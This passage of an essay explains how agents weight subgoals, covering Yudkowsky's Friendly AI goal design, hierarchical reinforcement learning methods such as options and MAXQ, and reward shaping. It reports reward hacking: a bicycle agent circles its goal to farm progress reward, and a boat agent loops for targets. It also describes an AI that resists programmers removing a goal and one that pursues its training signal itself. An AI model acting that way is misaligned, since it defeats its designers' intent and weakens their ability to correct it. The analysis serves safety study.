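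The AI keeps believing in a link through many more failures if it expects the link to work only rarely. Suppose the programmers tell the AI that curiosity produces a very large payoff about once in a thousand tries, and the AI believes this with 98 per cent confidence. By Yudkowsky's calculation, its confidence is still 90 per cent after 1,694 failures in a row and falls to 10 per cent only after 6,086. Curiosity can therefore be as persistent as a human drive while remaining a subgoal.

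The same persistence wastes effort when the programmers' affirmation is false. If each try subtracts 1 unit of desirability and a discovery adds 10,000, the AI expects to gain 10 per try when the link is real. Trying is therefore worthwhile as long as the AI's confidence in the link stays above 10 per cent. If the programmers were wrong, the AI would make about 6,000 useless tries before giving up.

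Yudkowsky suspected, but did not prove, that this way of deciding is consistent, meaning that an agent which took its future attempts into account would make the same choices. That seems right if the AI wants only one noise, but not if it will also want a noise on ten later occasions. A third flash has slightly less than a 1 per cent chance of showing that the method works after all, and each later flash would then be worth about 93. The chance of learning this is worth nearly 9, far more than the expected loss of 0.07. The AI should therefore try again, but an agent that considers each attempt separately would give up.

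### Keeping the weights current

Yudkowsky accepts that real agents store results. He describes subgoals themselves as cached steps between decisions and supergoals, and says an agent with unlimited computing power could do without them. He argues that recomputing weights adds little computation because retracing a plan takes far less work than inventing it. Once the agent has found a plan with twenty links, it can recheck the links one by one without repeating the search. He claims that a well-designed system of this kind would never be more than 1 per cent slower than one based on association, but he offers this as a challenge to critics and has no measurements to support it.

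By rechecking the links, an agent can confirm that a plan still leads to its goal, but it can't learn what else the plan will do. Dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window gets rid of it, but the agent has to look for people on the pavement to see why this is a bad idea. Yudkowsky suggests building a plan with rules of thumb that take little computation, then making one wider check before carrying it out. A quick test decides how wide the check should be, so that dropping a refrigerator gets more thought than opening a bottle of Coke. This test can fail. In one of his examples, an AI damages its whole memory through a million small decisions, each affecting only 64 kilobytes and none big enough to trigger a wider check.

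A stored shortcut can also stop serving its subgoal. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who, for eight weeks, asks an AI for the time only between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI answers 6:13 because it has got into the habit of starting with a six. He proposes recording the subgoal behind each shortcut, so that the AI can drop the shortcut when the subgoal lapses. That wouldn't help here, because the AI still has the subgoal of telling the programmer the time. He also proposes a quick check before any habitual action, which would catch the mistake.

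The design deals better with deliberate changes to a weight. Suppose a subgoal has a 90 per cent chance of leading to its parent goal, and the AI could change the stored figure to 100 per cent. If it did, it would spend more time on that subgoal and less on others, but the subgoal would be no more likely to work. An AI that predicts this has no reason to make the change, but one that can't look far enough ahead might still make it. For young AIs, Yudkowsky therefore falls back on something close to Lenat's ban. The programmers affirm that changes to the goal system are very likely to do harm, and the AI leaves the system alone until it can predict the results of a change in detail.

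### What the links can't correct

Each weight in the design is only as reliable as the predictions behind it. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire. Experience usually corrects such a belief, but only after the agent has acted on it, and some mistakes destroy what the agent would need to try again.

Better predictions don't help if the terminal goal is wrong. The AI that destroys the solar system to solve the Riemann hypothesis may already give every subgoal the right weight for that terminal goal, and more accurate links between the subgoals and the goal would only make it more efficient.

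Yudkowsky argues that an agent with three terminal goals, if certain of them, will resist a programmer who tries to remove one, because it predicts that its future self would then achieve only the other two. He therefore wants the AI to treat its terminal goals as a best guess about what Friendliness is, and the programmers' corrections as evidence. He warns that attaching probabilities to terminal goals isn't enough. Unless the designers are very careful, the goals will become proxies for whatever signal adjusts them, and the AI will have a reason to pursue the signal itself.

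Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, doubted that anyone could predict from first principles whether such a goal system would remain stable. He compared the problem to predicting the weather and expected serious study to begin only when researchers had AIs of roughly chimpanzee intelligence to experiment with. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: supergoal stability*, replied that a mind trying to improve itself makes choices, and that people who see only random drift will miss what keeps it stable. This reply describes what the AI would be like if the design succeeded, but it gives no independent reason to expect success, and Yudkowsky had no working system on which to test it.

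### Yudkowsky's later view of means and ends

By 2007, Yudkowsky regretted the word "supergoal". He explains in *Fake Utility Functions* that he had meant "super" in the sense of "parent", the point in a network from which a link starts, but some readers had looked for the one supreme goal from which all of ethics would follow. He argues that humans have no such goal. A mother's love for her daughter, for example, isn't derived from any other value, and people have many such values. An agent's terminal goal can have any number of parts, and leaving out even one important human value could be disastrous.

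The essay also suggests a way to tell which of two values is the means. Yudkowsky imagines someone who claims that only complexity is worth wanting, and defends this by saying that a superintelligence devoted to complexity would encourage mothers to love their children. If complexity were really this person's terminal goal, a mother's love would be good only because it made the world more complex. By using love to justify complexity, the person shows that love is the end and complexity the means.

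*Creating Friendly AI* concludes that substituting means for ends will require an endless series of patches, because the system doesn't contain the source of its instructions. The programmers of the traffic-control AI could add a rule against hitting pedestrians. They would then need rules for cyclists and for ambulances stuck behind a red light, and they would have to think of each rule before the AI did the damage.

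## Choosing among subtasks in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers were already building systems in which a subgoal's weight was only a prediction, though Yudkowsky had no working one himself. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to complete several subtasks and which one to start next. It usually starts the subtask with the highest value, so each subtask's weight is a prediction of reward that the agent corrects from experience.

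The main reason to divide a task this way is to learn it faster. As in the chest example, a long path takes many trips to learn. Dietterich (2008), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives this as a reason why "flat" methods, which treat a task as one long series of single steps, do badly on large problems. Treating several steps as one choice shortens the series.

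### What an option is worth

An option is a course of action that the agent chooses as a unit, though it may take many steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced the idea in the late 1990s. *Explicit-Implicit Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Tasks with Sparse Reward* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) defines an option by the states where it can start, the policy it follows and the states where it ends. In the chest example, fetching the key is an option that can start anywhere between the starting point and the key. Its policy is to walk east, and it ends at the key.

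The value of choosing an option is the reward the agent collects on the way plus the discounted value of the place where the option ends. If the option starts in state s and reaches state s′ after N steps, this is:

Q(s, option) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(N−1) r_N + γ^N V(s′) ]

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Fetching the key takes two steps, gives no reward along the way, and ends in a state with value 7.29, so its value is 0.9² × 7.29, or 5.90. The step-by-step learner eventually learns the same weight.

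Suppose an agent with options already knows how to walk to the key and from the key to the chest, and makes one temporal-difference update per option. With the same step size of 0.5, the weight at the start passes the coin's 1.80 on the fourth trip, instead of the tenth without options.

A badly chosen set of options can leave the agent unable to follow the best policy. The designer can avoid this by also letting the agent choose single steps, but Dietterich warns that the options may then slow learning.

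### One decision in the taxi task

Dietterich's MAXQ method builds on work he published in 1998. The designer divides a task into smaller and smaller subtasks, down to single actions. The agent then learns a value for each part.

His main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid with four marked squares: red, blue, green and yellow. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to another. The reward is −1 for each action, 20 for delivering the passenger, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. The whole task, Root, has two subtasks, Get and Put. In each, the taxi uses a further subtask, Navigate, to reach the right square, and then picks up or puts down the passenger.

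MAXQ splits the value of choosing a subtask in two:

Q(parent, s, subtask) = V(subtask, s) + C(parent, s, subtask)

V is the reward the agent earns during the subtask. C, the completion value, is the reward it earns after the subtask ends and before the parent task is finished, discounted back to the start of the subtask.

In Dietterich's worked example, the taxi is one square south of red, where the passenger is waiting, and blue is seven moves from red. Rewards are not discounted. The taxi's first move north is part of three tasks, and each task has its own value split.

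| Task | What the agent chooses | Earned during the choice (V) | Earned afterwards within the task (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate to red | Move north | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Get | Navigate to red | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Root | Get | −2 | 12 | 10 |

The total in each row becomes V in the next. Getting the passenger takes one move and one pickup, for a total reward of −2. Delivering the passenger then takes seven moves and one more action but brings a reward of 20, for a total of 12. The weight of Get is therefore −2 + 12 = 10.

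An agent that ranked subtasks only by the reward earned during each one would count Get as a loss. Get's weight comes from C, which measures what an instrumental subgoal contributes to the rest of the task. Once the passenger is in the taxi, Put, by contrast, earns 12 during the subtask and nothing afterwards.

The split also lets the agent reuse what it learns. If the passenger wanted to go somewhere only four moves from red, C would rise to 15 and the total to 13, but the value of Get would still be −2. The agent can therefore ignore the destination while it learns how to get passengers. MAXQ depends on leaving out irrelevant information in this way. Otherwise, it would have to store 14,000 numbers for the taxi task, compared with 3,000 for a flat learner. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than the flat learner when it left out such information.

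Normally the taxi completes a subtask before it chooses another at the same level. Dietterich also describes running the learned program so that the agent compares all its options again at every step and can abandon a subtask as soon as a better option appears. This often earns more reward, but it takes more learning because the agent needs accurate values for states in the middle of a subtask as well as for those where one ends.

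### Pseudo-reward and the nearer door

Some subtasks can end in several states, and the agent needs to know which of them are good. In MAXQ, the designer therefore assigns each possible end state a number called a pseudo-reward. Dietterich usually gave successful end states a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a large penalty, such as −100.

Adding pseudo-rewards to the real ones would distort every value above the subtask. If the designer gave Get a bonus of 5 for ending with the passenger aboard, Get's value would appear to be 3 instead of −2, and the whole trip's value would appear to be 15 instead of 10, although the taxi would collect no more real reward than before. Dietterich's solution is to learn two completion values. The agent uses one, which includes the pseudo-reward, only to choose actions inside the subtask, and uses the other, which excludes it, to calculate what the subtask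 is worth to its parent. This avoids the double counting that occurs when a designer rewards an agent for reaching valuable states.

A pseudo-reward still affects where a subtask ends, which can harm the rest of the task. Dietterich shows this with a robot that starts in a room with two exits and has to reach a goal in the next room. Each move earns a reward of -1. The goal is 2 moves from the upper exit and 6 from the lower one. The subtask of leaving the room gives both exits a pseudo-reward of 0, so the robot learns to take whichever exit is nearer to where it starts.

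Suppose the robot stands two moves from the lower exit and four from the upper one. It takes the shortest route out of the first room, through the lower exit, and then the shortest route across the second. This takes 8 moves in all, but leaving by the upper exit would have taken 6. Dietterich calls such a policy recursively optimal because the policy for each subtask is the best by that subtask's own standard, given how the agent carries out the smaller subtasks within it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward possible with the given set of subtasks. MAXQ's learning algorithm guarantees only recursive optimality.

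Pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper exit and −6 for the lower one would fix the problem, because they are the true values of those places. The robot would then compare −4 − 2 with −2 − 6 and go up. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved much of the task. Dean and Lin proposed in 1995 to start with guesses, solve the task, correct the guesses from the result and repeat. They proved that this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the task repeatedly can take as long as solving it once without subtasks.

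Dietterich accepts the weaker guarantee so that the agent can learn a subtask without knowing what will come next. A robot that learns to leave by the nearest exit can use that skill wherever the goal is, but one that learns with −2 and −6 would have to relearn it if someone moved the goal to the other end of the next room.

A small mistake in defining when a subtask ends can do far more damage. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer models the second room's subtask on the first's, which ends when the robot leaves the room, so that the second ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves. Unless the robot is already close to the goal, the quickest way to finish the second subtask is to go back through a door. It then has to leave the first room again, so it goes back and forth forever, completing one subtask after another and receiving a reward of −1 for each move.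 Counting only the goal as success removes the loop here, but Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and expected them to be hard to avoid in more complicated tasks.

### Counting what comes after a goal

The robot at the two exits treats leaving the room as the end of the matter. An agent that chooses its own goals can make the same mistake with all of them. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, examines a recent design in which the agent picks a goal, picks actions to reach it, and decides for itself when to declare the goal done. Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who proposed the design, value one goal at a time. In Murphy's version, the value of pursuing goal g is:

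V_g(z) = max over a, d of E[ R + (1 − d) V_g(z′) ]

Here z is the agent's summary of its current situation, z′ is its summary after the next step, a is its action, and R is the reward for the step. The decision d is 1 if the agent declares the goal done and 0 if it continues. When d is 1, the last term disappears, so nothing that happens afterward counts.

Murphy's alternative adds the value of the best goal the agent could pursue next:

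W_g(z) = max over a, d of E[ R + γ { (1 − d) W_g(z′) + d H(z′) } ]

H(z′) is the highest W that any goal has in the new situation.

Suppose a robot has two parcels to deliver, each one step away. Delivering the cellar parcel gives a reward of 6, but the robot can't get back out of the cellar. Delivering the attic parcel gives a reward of 5, and afterwards the cellar is still one step away. The one-goal values are 6 for the cellar and 5 for the attic, so a robot that chooses by one-goal value goes to the cellar and never delivers the attic parcel. With γ at 0.9, the continuing value of the cellar is still 6, because the robot can't make another delivery from there. The continuing value of the attic is 5 + 0.9 × 6, or 10.4, so a robot that chooses by continuing value goes to the attic first and delivers both parcels.

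The extra term plays the same role as the completion value in MAXQ and the last term in the value of an option, so it isn't a new idea. Murphy notes that it leads back to the standard equation for options. Murphy's note is useful mainly for showing what a design loses by omitting the term.

The correction also makes each weight depend on another estimate, H. If the robot wrongly predicts that it can climb out of the cellar and reach the attic in one step, it sets H in the cellar to 5. The cellar's continuing value becomes 6 + 0.9 × 5, or 10.5, which is just higher than the attic's value. Because H is the highest estimated value among the goals, overestimating any goal can raise it, but underestimating a goal can lower it only if that goal is the best one. Errors in H therefore tend to make endings look better than they are.

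An agent that decides when it has finished could also declare success too early. In Murphy's design, the agent gets the lowest reward for a false declaration. But it often can't observe directly whether it has succeeded, so it relies on a learned model to estimate this. A mistake in that model lets a false success earn full reward. Murphy says that training this model directly requires independent evidence, such as a label from the environment. A model that learned from its own estimates would get no information.

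### Goals that last one step or forever

When an agent learns where its options begin and end, the options can become useless. Murphy describes two ways this happens. If the agent declares every goal done after one step, it is only choosing single actions. If it never declares a goal done, one option covers the whole task and the agent has nothing left to schedule.

Reward alone doesn't prevent either outcome. In the chest example, an agent can walk east by choosing five goals that each last one step, two goals with a break at the key, or one goal that lasts all the way to the chest. All three have a value of 5.90, because the agent collects the same treasure after the same five steps. Only the two-goal option gives the agent a separate key-fetching skill that it could use elsewhere.

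Murphy suggests adding a term to the training objective that favours goals of a sensible length, such as a penalty for each new choice or a minimum duration. If each choice carries a penalty of 0.1, then ignoring discounting, five one-step goals incur a total of 0.5, two goals incur 0.2, and one long goal incurs 0.1. This penalty stops goals from shrinking but is smallest for a single goal, so the designer needs something else to keep the boundary between goals at the key. Murphy adds that an agent that also learns its set of goals may need further constraints to avoid duplicates and goals it can't reach.

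The note has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often either kind of collapse happens or how well the remedies work. Its theoretical argument does show that a designer can't tell from the reward an agent collects whether the agent's subgoals are useful units.

### Learning which subgoal to pick

Learned scheduling has worked in some earlier experiments. Rafati and Noelle (2018), in *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with two levels. The upper level usually picked the subgoal with the highest learned value, but a fifth of the time it picked one at random to explore. The lower level learned to reach whatever subgoal it was given, with an internal reward of 1 for success and −1 for any other ordinary move. The agent found its own candidate subgoals by looking for unusually large rewards in its experience and by grouping similar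 positions.

The agent was tested in a world of four connected rooms. It received a reward of 10 for reaching a key and another 40 for reaching a lock while carrying the key. It soon solved the task in more than 90 per cent of trips, and after about 40,000 of its 100,000 practice trips it succeeded every time.

A flat learner with a similar network reached the key and then stayed near it. Rafati and Noelle attribute this to the high local reward. The agent easily found the key's reward of 10, but it had to cross more rooms to discover the lock's reward of 40, and even frequent random moves didn't take it that far.

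The flat learner was also handicapped because it could see its position but not whether it was carrying the key, so it had to store the same values for a square before and after the pickup. A square beside the key could keep a high value after the agent took the key, and this alone might have kept the agent there. The two-level agent saw the same positions, but its upper level learned to change the subgoal after the pickup, so the current subgoal indicated whether the agent had picked up the key. The comparison shows that two levels helped in this task, but not how much of the flat learner's failure came from the reward.

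Learned weights cause a different problem when an agent also uses them to generate new subgoals. Cheng and Brown (2024) pointed out in *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL* that the quality of these subgoals depends indirectly on the quality of the value estimates. One method they cite looks for subgoals at the midpoint of the value function. If the estimates are wrong early in training, the agent practises reaching badly placed subgoals, and it has to correct the estimates using experience that comes largely from this practice.

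Cheng and Brown avoid the loop by training a subgoal generator without any value estimates. They let an agent wander at random, delete the part of its path between two visits to the same place, and take subgoals from the more direct route that remains. They score a subgoal by dividing the shortest distance to the goal by the distance via the subgoal. If the goal is 10 steps away and the route through the subgoal takes 12, the score is 0.83. On a random network and in a four-room grid, subgoals from the shortened paths scored better than those from the original paths, and much better than subgoals chosen at random. None of the three methods used value estimates, so the scores don't measure how much harm the feedback does.

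Other designs keep the value estimates but rely on them less. Wang and colleagues use the learned value function to choose among candidate subgoals, and use recorded experience to favour candidates that the robot can reach. Their example is a robot arm that has to open a drawer with a block in front of it. Many of the block positions that the generator might propose would overlap with the drawer, so they would be useless as subgoals whatever their estimated value.

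In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) rank subgoals by their causal effect on the final goal. They measure this effect as the chance of reaching the final goal if the agent has achieved the subgoal, minus the chance if it hasn't. Yudkowsky's design also subtracts what would have happened anyway. In their example, a craftsman needs both wood and stone to make a pickaxe. He first learns to collect each, then collects one on purpose in many games and watches what becomes possible.

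The example also shows why a subgoal may have no single correct weight. Stone has no effect on the craftsman's chance of making a pickaxe if he has no wood and can't get any, but it may be all he still needs if he has wood. Khorasani and colleagues therefore define the effect for sets of subgoals and state which other subgoals remain unachieved. They report that choosing what to explore this way requires less training than choosing at random, both in theory and in tests that included Minecraft.

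### Milestones that the learner couldn't reach

An agent could also take its desirability weights from a model that has some prior knowledge of the task. In October 2026, Ma, Yang and colleagues tried this in *Can Jev Be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of answers or gives ratings instead of writing text.

Jev's ratings can't replace learned values because an agent can rank the ratings but can't meaningfully add or discount them. To calculate an option's value, the agent adds the reward it collects along the way to the discounted value of the state where the option ends. A rating of "high" is better than one of "medium", but the agent can't tell from these ratings whether the difference is worth three extra steps.

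A ranking is enough to choose a milestone, so Ma and colleagues had Jev pick one from a list that included getting a key and opening a door. The learner received a small bonus of 0.025 the first time it completed the chosen milestone, up to a total of 0.1 per episode. In the main test, the learner didn't receive Jev's choice as input. The choice changed the learner's reward, but the learner didn't have a separate skill for each subgoal, as a true hierarchical agent would.

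The test used two small grid worlds, one with a locked door and one with four rooms. After 20,000 steps with Jev choosing the milestones, the learner had a success rate of zero in both. It also ended at zero when milestones were chosen at random or by a hand-written rule, and when there were none. In the four-room world, it briefly reached 10 per cent with Jev's choices before falling back to zero. When the rule chose the milestones, telling the learner its goal or rewarding it for progress didn't help either.

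These are single runs, so they can't rule out a small benefit. But every selector failed, which suggests that the choice of milestone wasn't the main obstacle. Jev solved all 50 test episodes in the world with the locked door when it controlled the agent directly with a memory of the map, so it could work out what to do there. The learner couldn't complete the milestones often enough to learn from the extra reward.

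Training the lower level first gave mixed results. After 50,000 steps of pretraining and 50,000 more with chosen goals, Jev's choices scored 382.7 in the game Seaquest, compared with 345.3 for random choices. In Freeway, Jev's choices scored 17.2, compared with 19.7 for random ones. Jev was more useful in some of the paper's other experiments, where it advised the learner on single actions, judged how new an experience was, or rated which stored experiences were worth learning from again.

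The problem is clearest in records from earlier runs of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must get past ladders and traps to fetch a key. Jev chose the key in 77.1 per cent of its selections, or 481,153 times across three runs, and the agent completed that goal twice. Overall, the agent completed 0.36 per cent of the goals Jev chose, compared with 1.98 per cent of goals chosen at random. Jev's frequent choice of the key accounts for most of the gap, since these figures imply that the agent completed about 1.6 per cent of Jev's other choices.

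The key matters in this game, but Jev received a description of the scene and the rules without any record of how often the agent succeeded at each goal. Its choices could therefore reflect how important the key was, but not how likely the agent was to get it. A learned option value includes both, because every failed attempt lowers the average. The agent got the key twice in 481,153 attempts, so an agent that relied on its own record would expect to succeed about once in 240,000 tries and would almost always have had something better to practise first.

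## The bicycle that circled its goal

The small bonus that Ma and colleagues gave for each milestone is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding reward for intermediate progress so that an agent learns faster. They gave it only the first time the learner completed a milestone. Without a limit like this, an agent may keep collecting the reward for progress and never finish the task. The best-known early case involves a simulated bicycle.

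In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. The program used Sarsa(λ), a temporal-difference method that learns a value for each action in each state. The method also keeps a fading record of recent actions, so a penalty lowers the values of the actions that led up to it.

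Balancing alone was hard to learn. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a program that learned to balance with a penalty for falling over as its only feedback. At each step it received the bicycle's lean, the position of the handlebars and how both were changing, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. The average learner fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

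A program whose bicycle falls after 7 metres is unlikely to reach a distant goal by chance, so it would learn very little from a reward given only at the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm borrowed a method from behavioural psychology, in which a trainer teaches an animal a difficult trick by rewarding steps towards it. They rewarded the program for getting closer to the goal. As Marklund and colleagues recount, the program learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving. Riding away carried no penalty, and a steady circle is also a stable way to ride. Accounts differ on whether the circles lay around the goal or near the starting point, but the lack of a penalty explains circling in either place.

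### What a lap is worth

Suppose the program receives a reward of 1 for each metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. The bicycle is about 100 metres from the goal and rides in a circle 40 metres across, so its distance from the goal varies between 80 and 120 metres. Ignoring discounting, every lap earns 40. Riding straight to the goal earns 100, but only once, so circling earns more in total after three laps. If arriving earned another 1,000, circling would still earn more after 28 laps.

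A bicycle riding in a perfect circle centred on the goal would earn nothing, because its distance from the goal would never change. To keep earning reward, it has to move away from the goal and then approach it again.

If the program also loses 1 for each metre the bicycle moves away from the goal, a lap earns 40 − 40 = 0. Any other closed path also earns 0, because the bicycle ends as far from the goal as it started. Riding to the goal still earns 100.

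OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Instead, its agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent's average score was 20 per cent higher than human players'.

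### Deriving a reward that no loop can collect

Penalizing losses isn't quite enough to prevent loops when later reward counts for less. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 10 by stepping onto a good square and loses 10 by stepping off it. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as only 9. Each round trip therefore earns 1, and stepping back and forth forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.81), or 5.26.

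Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave the general rule for avoiding such loops. The designer attaches a number to each state, which they call its potential and write as Φ. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. In the example, stepping onto the good square now earns 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9. Stepping off gives −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes a step later, so the round trip earns nothing.

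The same cancellation happens on any path. Over T moves, the added rewards sum to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from multiplying the second bracket by γ. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which makes this a telescoping sum. If the task continues forever and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

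Starting from state s, then, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Q is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and Q′ is that value with the added reward. Subtracting the same number from every action's value doesn't change their order, so the best action remains the best. The differences also stay the same, so a policy that earned 0.5 less than the best one before shaping still earns 0.5 less after it.

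This solves the problem from the chest example, where the designer's reward of 3 for picking up the key led the agent to drop it and pick it up forever. Suppose the designer instead assigns a potential of 3 to every state in which the agent holds the key and 0 to every other state. Picking up the key now adds a reward of 2.7, each further step with it adds −0.3, and dropping it adds −3. Once the agent has the key, the added rewards total −3 whether it carries the key to the chest or keeps dropping it and picking it up. Carrying the key to the chest is worth 7.29 − 3 = 4.29 and the loop is worth −3, so the agent goes to the chest.

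### What the theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based reward always preserves the best policy, and that any other added reward may change it unless the designer knows more about the task.

We can see why the second half is true by comparing two-move routes to a state where the agent can stay, which we'll call the rest state. From a state s, the agent can go there directly and wait one step, or it can go through another state, s′. If an added reward gives the same total on both routes for every s and s′, we can derive a potential from it with a little algebra. An added reward that isn't potential-based must therefore favour one route over the other for some s and s′.

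Suppose the added reward is 2 higher for going through s′ than for going directly. In a task where going directly earns 1 more of the original reward, the agent takes the detour because its total reward is 1 higher, even though it earns less of the original reward, which is what the designer cares about.

This shows only that the added reward does harm in at least one task. In the chest example, a plain reward of up to 1.71 for picking up the key changes nothing, because the treasure is still worth more than the loop. But the designer has to know the treasure's size and distance to be sure of this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

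The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state alone and the designer uses the same discount factor as the learner. The designer also has to be careful about how trips end, because the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), doesn't shrink to zero if a trip stops after a few steps.

Suppose the square with the coin has a potential of 8, and every other state has a potential of 0. Entering that square earns 7.2, and the trip ends there. If the agent keeps the 7.2, the coin is worth 1.80 + 7.20, or 9.00, which is more than the treasure's 5.90. The remedy is to treat the end of a trip as an extra state whose potential is always 0. The agent then gives back 8 when the trip ends, which counts as 7.2 from the start, so the coin is worth 1.80 again.

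Without discounting, the total reward stays finite only if the rewards eventually stop. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* therefore exclude one special state from the definition when the discount factor is 1, but include every state when it is lower.

Assume the bicycle's potential is the number of metres it has gained since the start, again without discounting, and that it resets to zero when the ride ends. A bicycle that falls after gaining 40 metres loses the 40 it earned in added rewards, and one that arrives after gaining 100 metres loses its 100. The added rewards sum to zero in both cases, so only the original rewards, such as a prize for arriving and a penalty for falling, can make arriving better than falling. If a designer drops the prize because the reward for progress seems to make it unnecessary, the bicycle earns nothing for arriving.

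That also limits how much the theorem could have helped with the boat race. DeepMind (2020) gives the race as an example of shaping that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. But as OpenAI describes the game, players get no direct reward for progress around the course, and the points for hitting targets were the score itself. Making those points potential-based would have stopped the circling, but getting the boat to race would also have required adding a reward for finishing.

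### A first guess or a repeated payment

A potential is a desirability weight that a designer assigns by hand. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares two learners with the same experience. One receives the shaping reward, and the other instead starts with the potential of each state added to its value estimates. Wiewiora proves that both make the same updates throughout learning.

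One update shows why. In the chest example, suppose the designer assigns a potential of 6 to the step before the chest and 8 to the chest. The first learner's estimates both start at zero. When it moves to the chest, it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 8 − 6, or 1.2, so its temporal-difference error is 1.2. The second learner receives no reward, but its estimates start at 6 and 8, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 6, which is also 1.2. With a step size of 0.5, the first learner's estimate for the step before the chest rises from 0 to 0.6, and the second's rises from 6 to 6.6. The two estimates still differ by 6, and the same reasoning shows that they will differ by 6 after every later update.

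Both learners also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between their options' values, as under the highest-weight and soft-max rules. They can behave differently if they pick options in proportion to their values. A learner that does this would choose an option worth 2 over one worth 1 about 67 per cent of the time, but adding a potential of 10 to both values would lower that to 52 per cent.

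The equivalence shows when an assigned weight is a guess that experience can revise. A potential affects early choices, but its influence fades with experience, just as the empty chest lowered the stored weight for fetching the key.

A reward of 3 for every pickup is different because the agent receives it each time, so experience only confirms it. The designer may have meant the 3 as a rough hint that the key is useful, but the learner can't tell that hint from a reward for something worth having for its own sake.

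The proof concerns learners for which the designer can set each state's starting estimate separately. In a neural network, changing the estimate for one state usually changes the estimates for others, so adding the reward may be more practical than setting the starting estimates.

### How much faster the agent learns

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not how quickly an agent finds it or what the agent does in the meantime. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance or on subgoals can greatly reduce learning time. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which a designer rarely knows in advance. With that potential in the chest example, the first step east earns 0.9 × 6.56 − 5.90, or 0, while stepping west to the coin earns 0.9 × 2 − 5.90, or −4.10. The agent can therefore learn from one trip west that going west is a mistake. Without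 shaping, it needed ten guided trips before the start's weight passed the coin's.

A plausible potential can also slow learning. Suppose a long wall stands between the bicycle and a goal 10 metres away, and the only gap is 30 metres along the wall. If the potential is based on straight-line distance, the program loses about 20 on the way to the gap and gets it back only after passing through. Going through the gap is still the best policy, but early in training the program incurs only the losses. By Wiewiora's result, using this potential is the same as starting with estimates that are too low near the gap, which a learner that explores little may never correct.

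Many designers use plain rewards for progress anyway, and some tasks are very hard to learn without them. In 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one brick on another. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm never learned the task. When they also rewarded approaching and grasping the brick, it learned to grasp but got no further. It learned the full task only after they added an intermediate reward for the stacking stage. Some versions of the reward went wrong. In one, the arm held the brick without stacking it, because letting go would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began.

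The arm was rewarded for being in a good state, although the useful step was reaching it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) makes the same distinction when it compares direct and potential-based shaping on a walking robot. Direct shaping rewards the current level of the potential, while potential-based shaping rewards an increase in it. An arm that receives 0.25 at every step while it holds a brick collects 1 in four steps and 10 in forty. Under potential-based shaping with a potential of 0.25 for holding the brick, it would gain at most 0.25 for the grasp, then lose a little at each step if later reward is discounted.

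### Rewards for curiosity

Some designers reward the agent for exploring, an approach called intrinsic motivation, instead of for approaching a particular goal. The agent might earn this reward by visiting somewhere new or seeing something it failed to predict. This can help an agent that would otherwise settle for the nearest coin, but it can also create a new loop. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever it sees something unpredictable, and a screen at the starting point shows random static. Watching the screen forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10, which is more than the treasure's 5.90.

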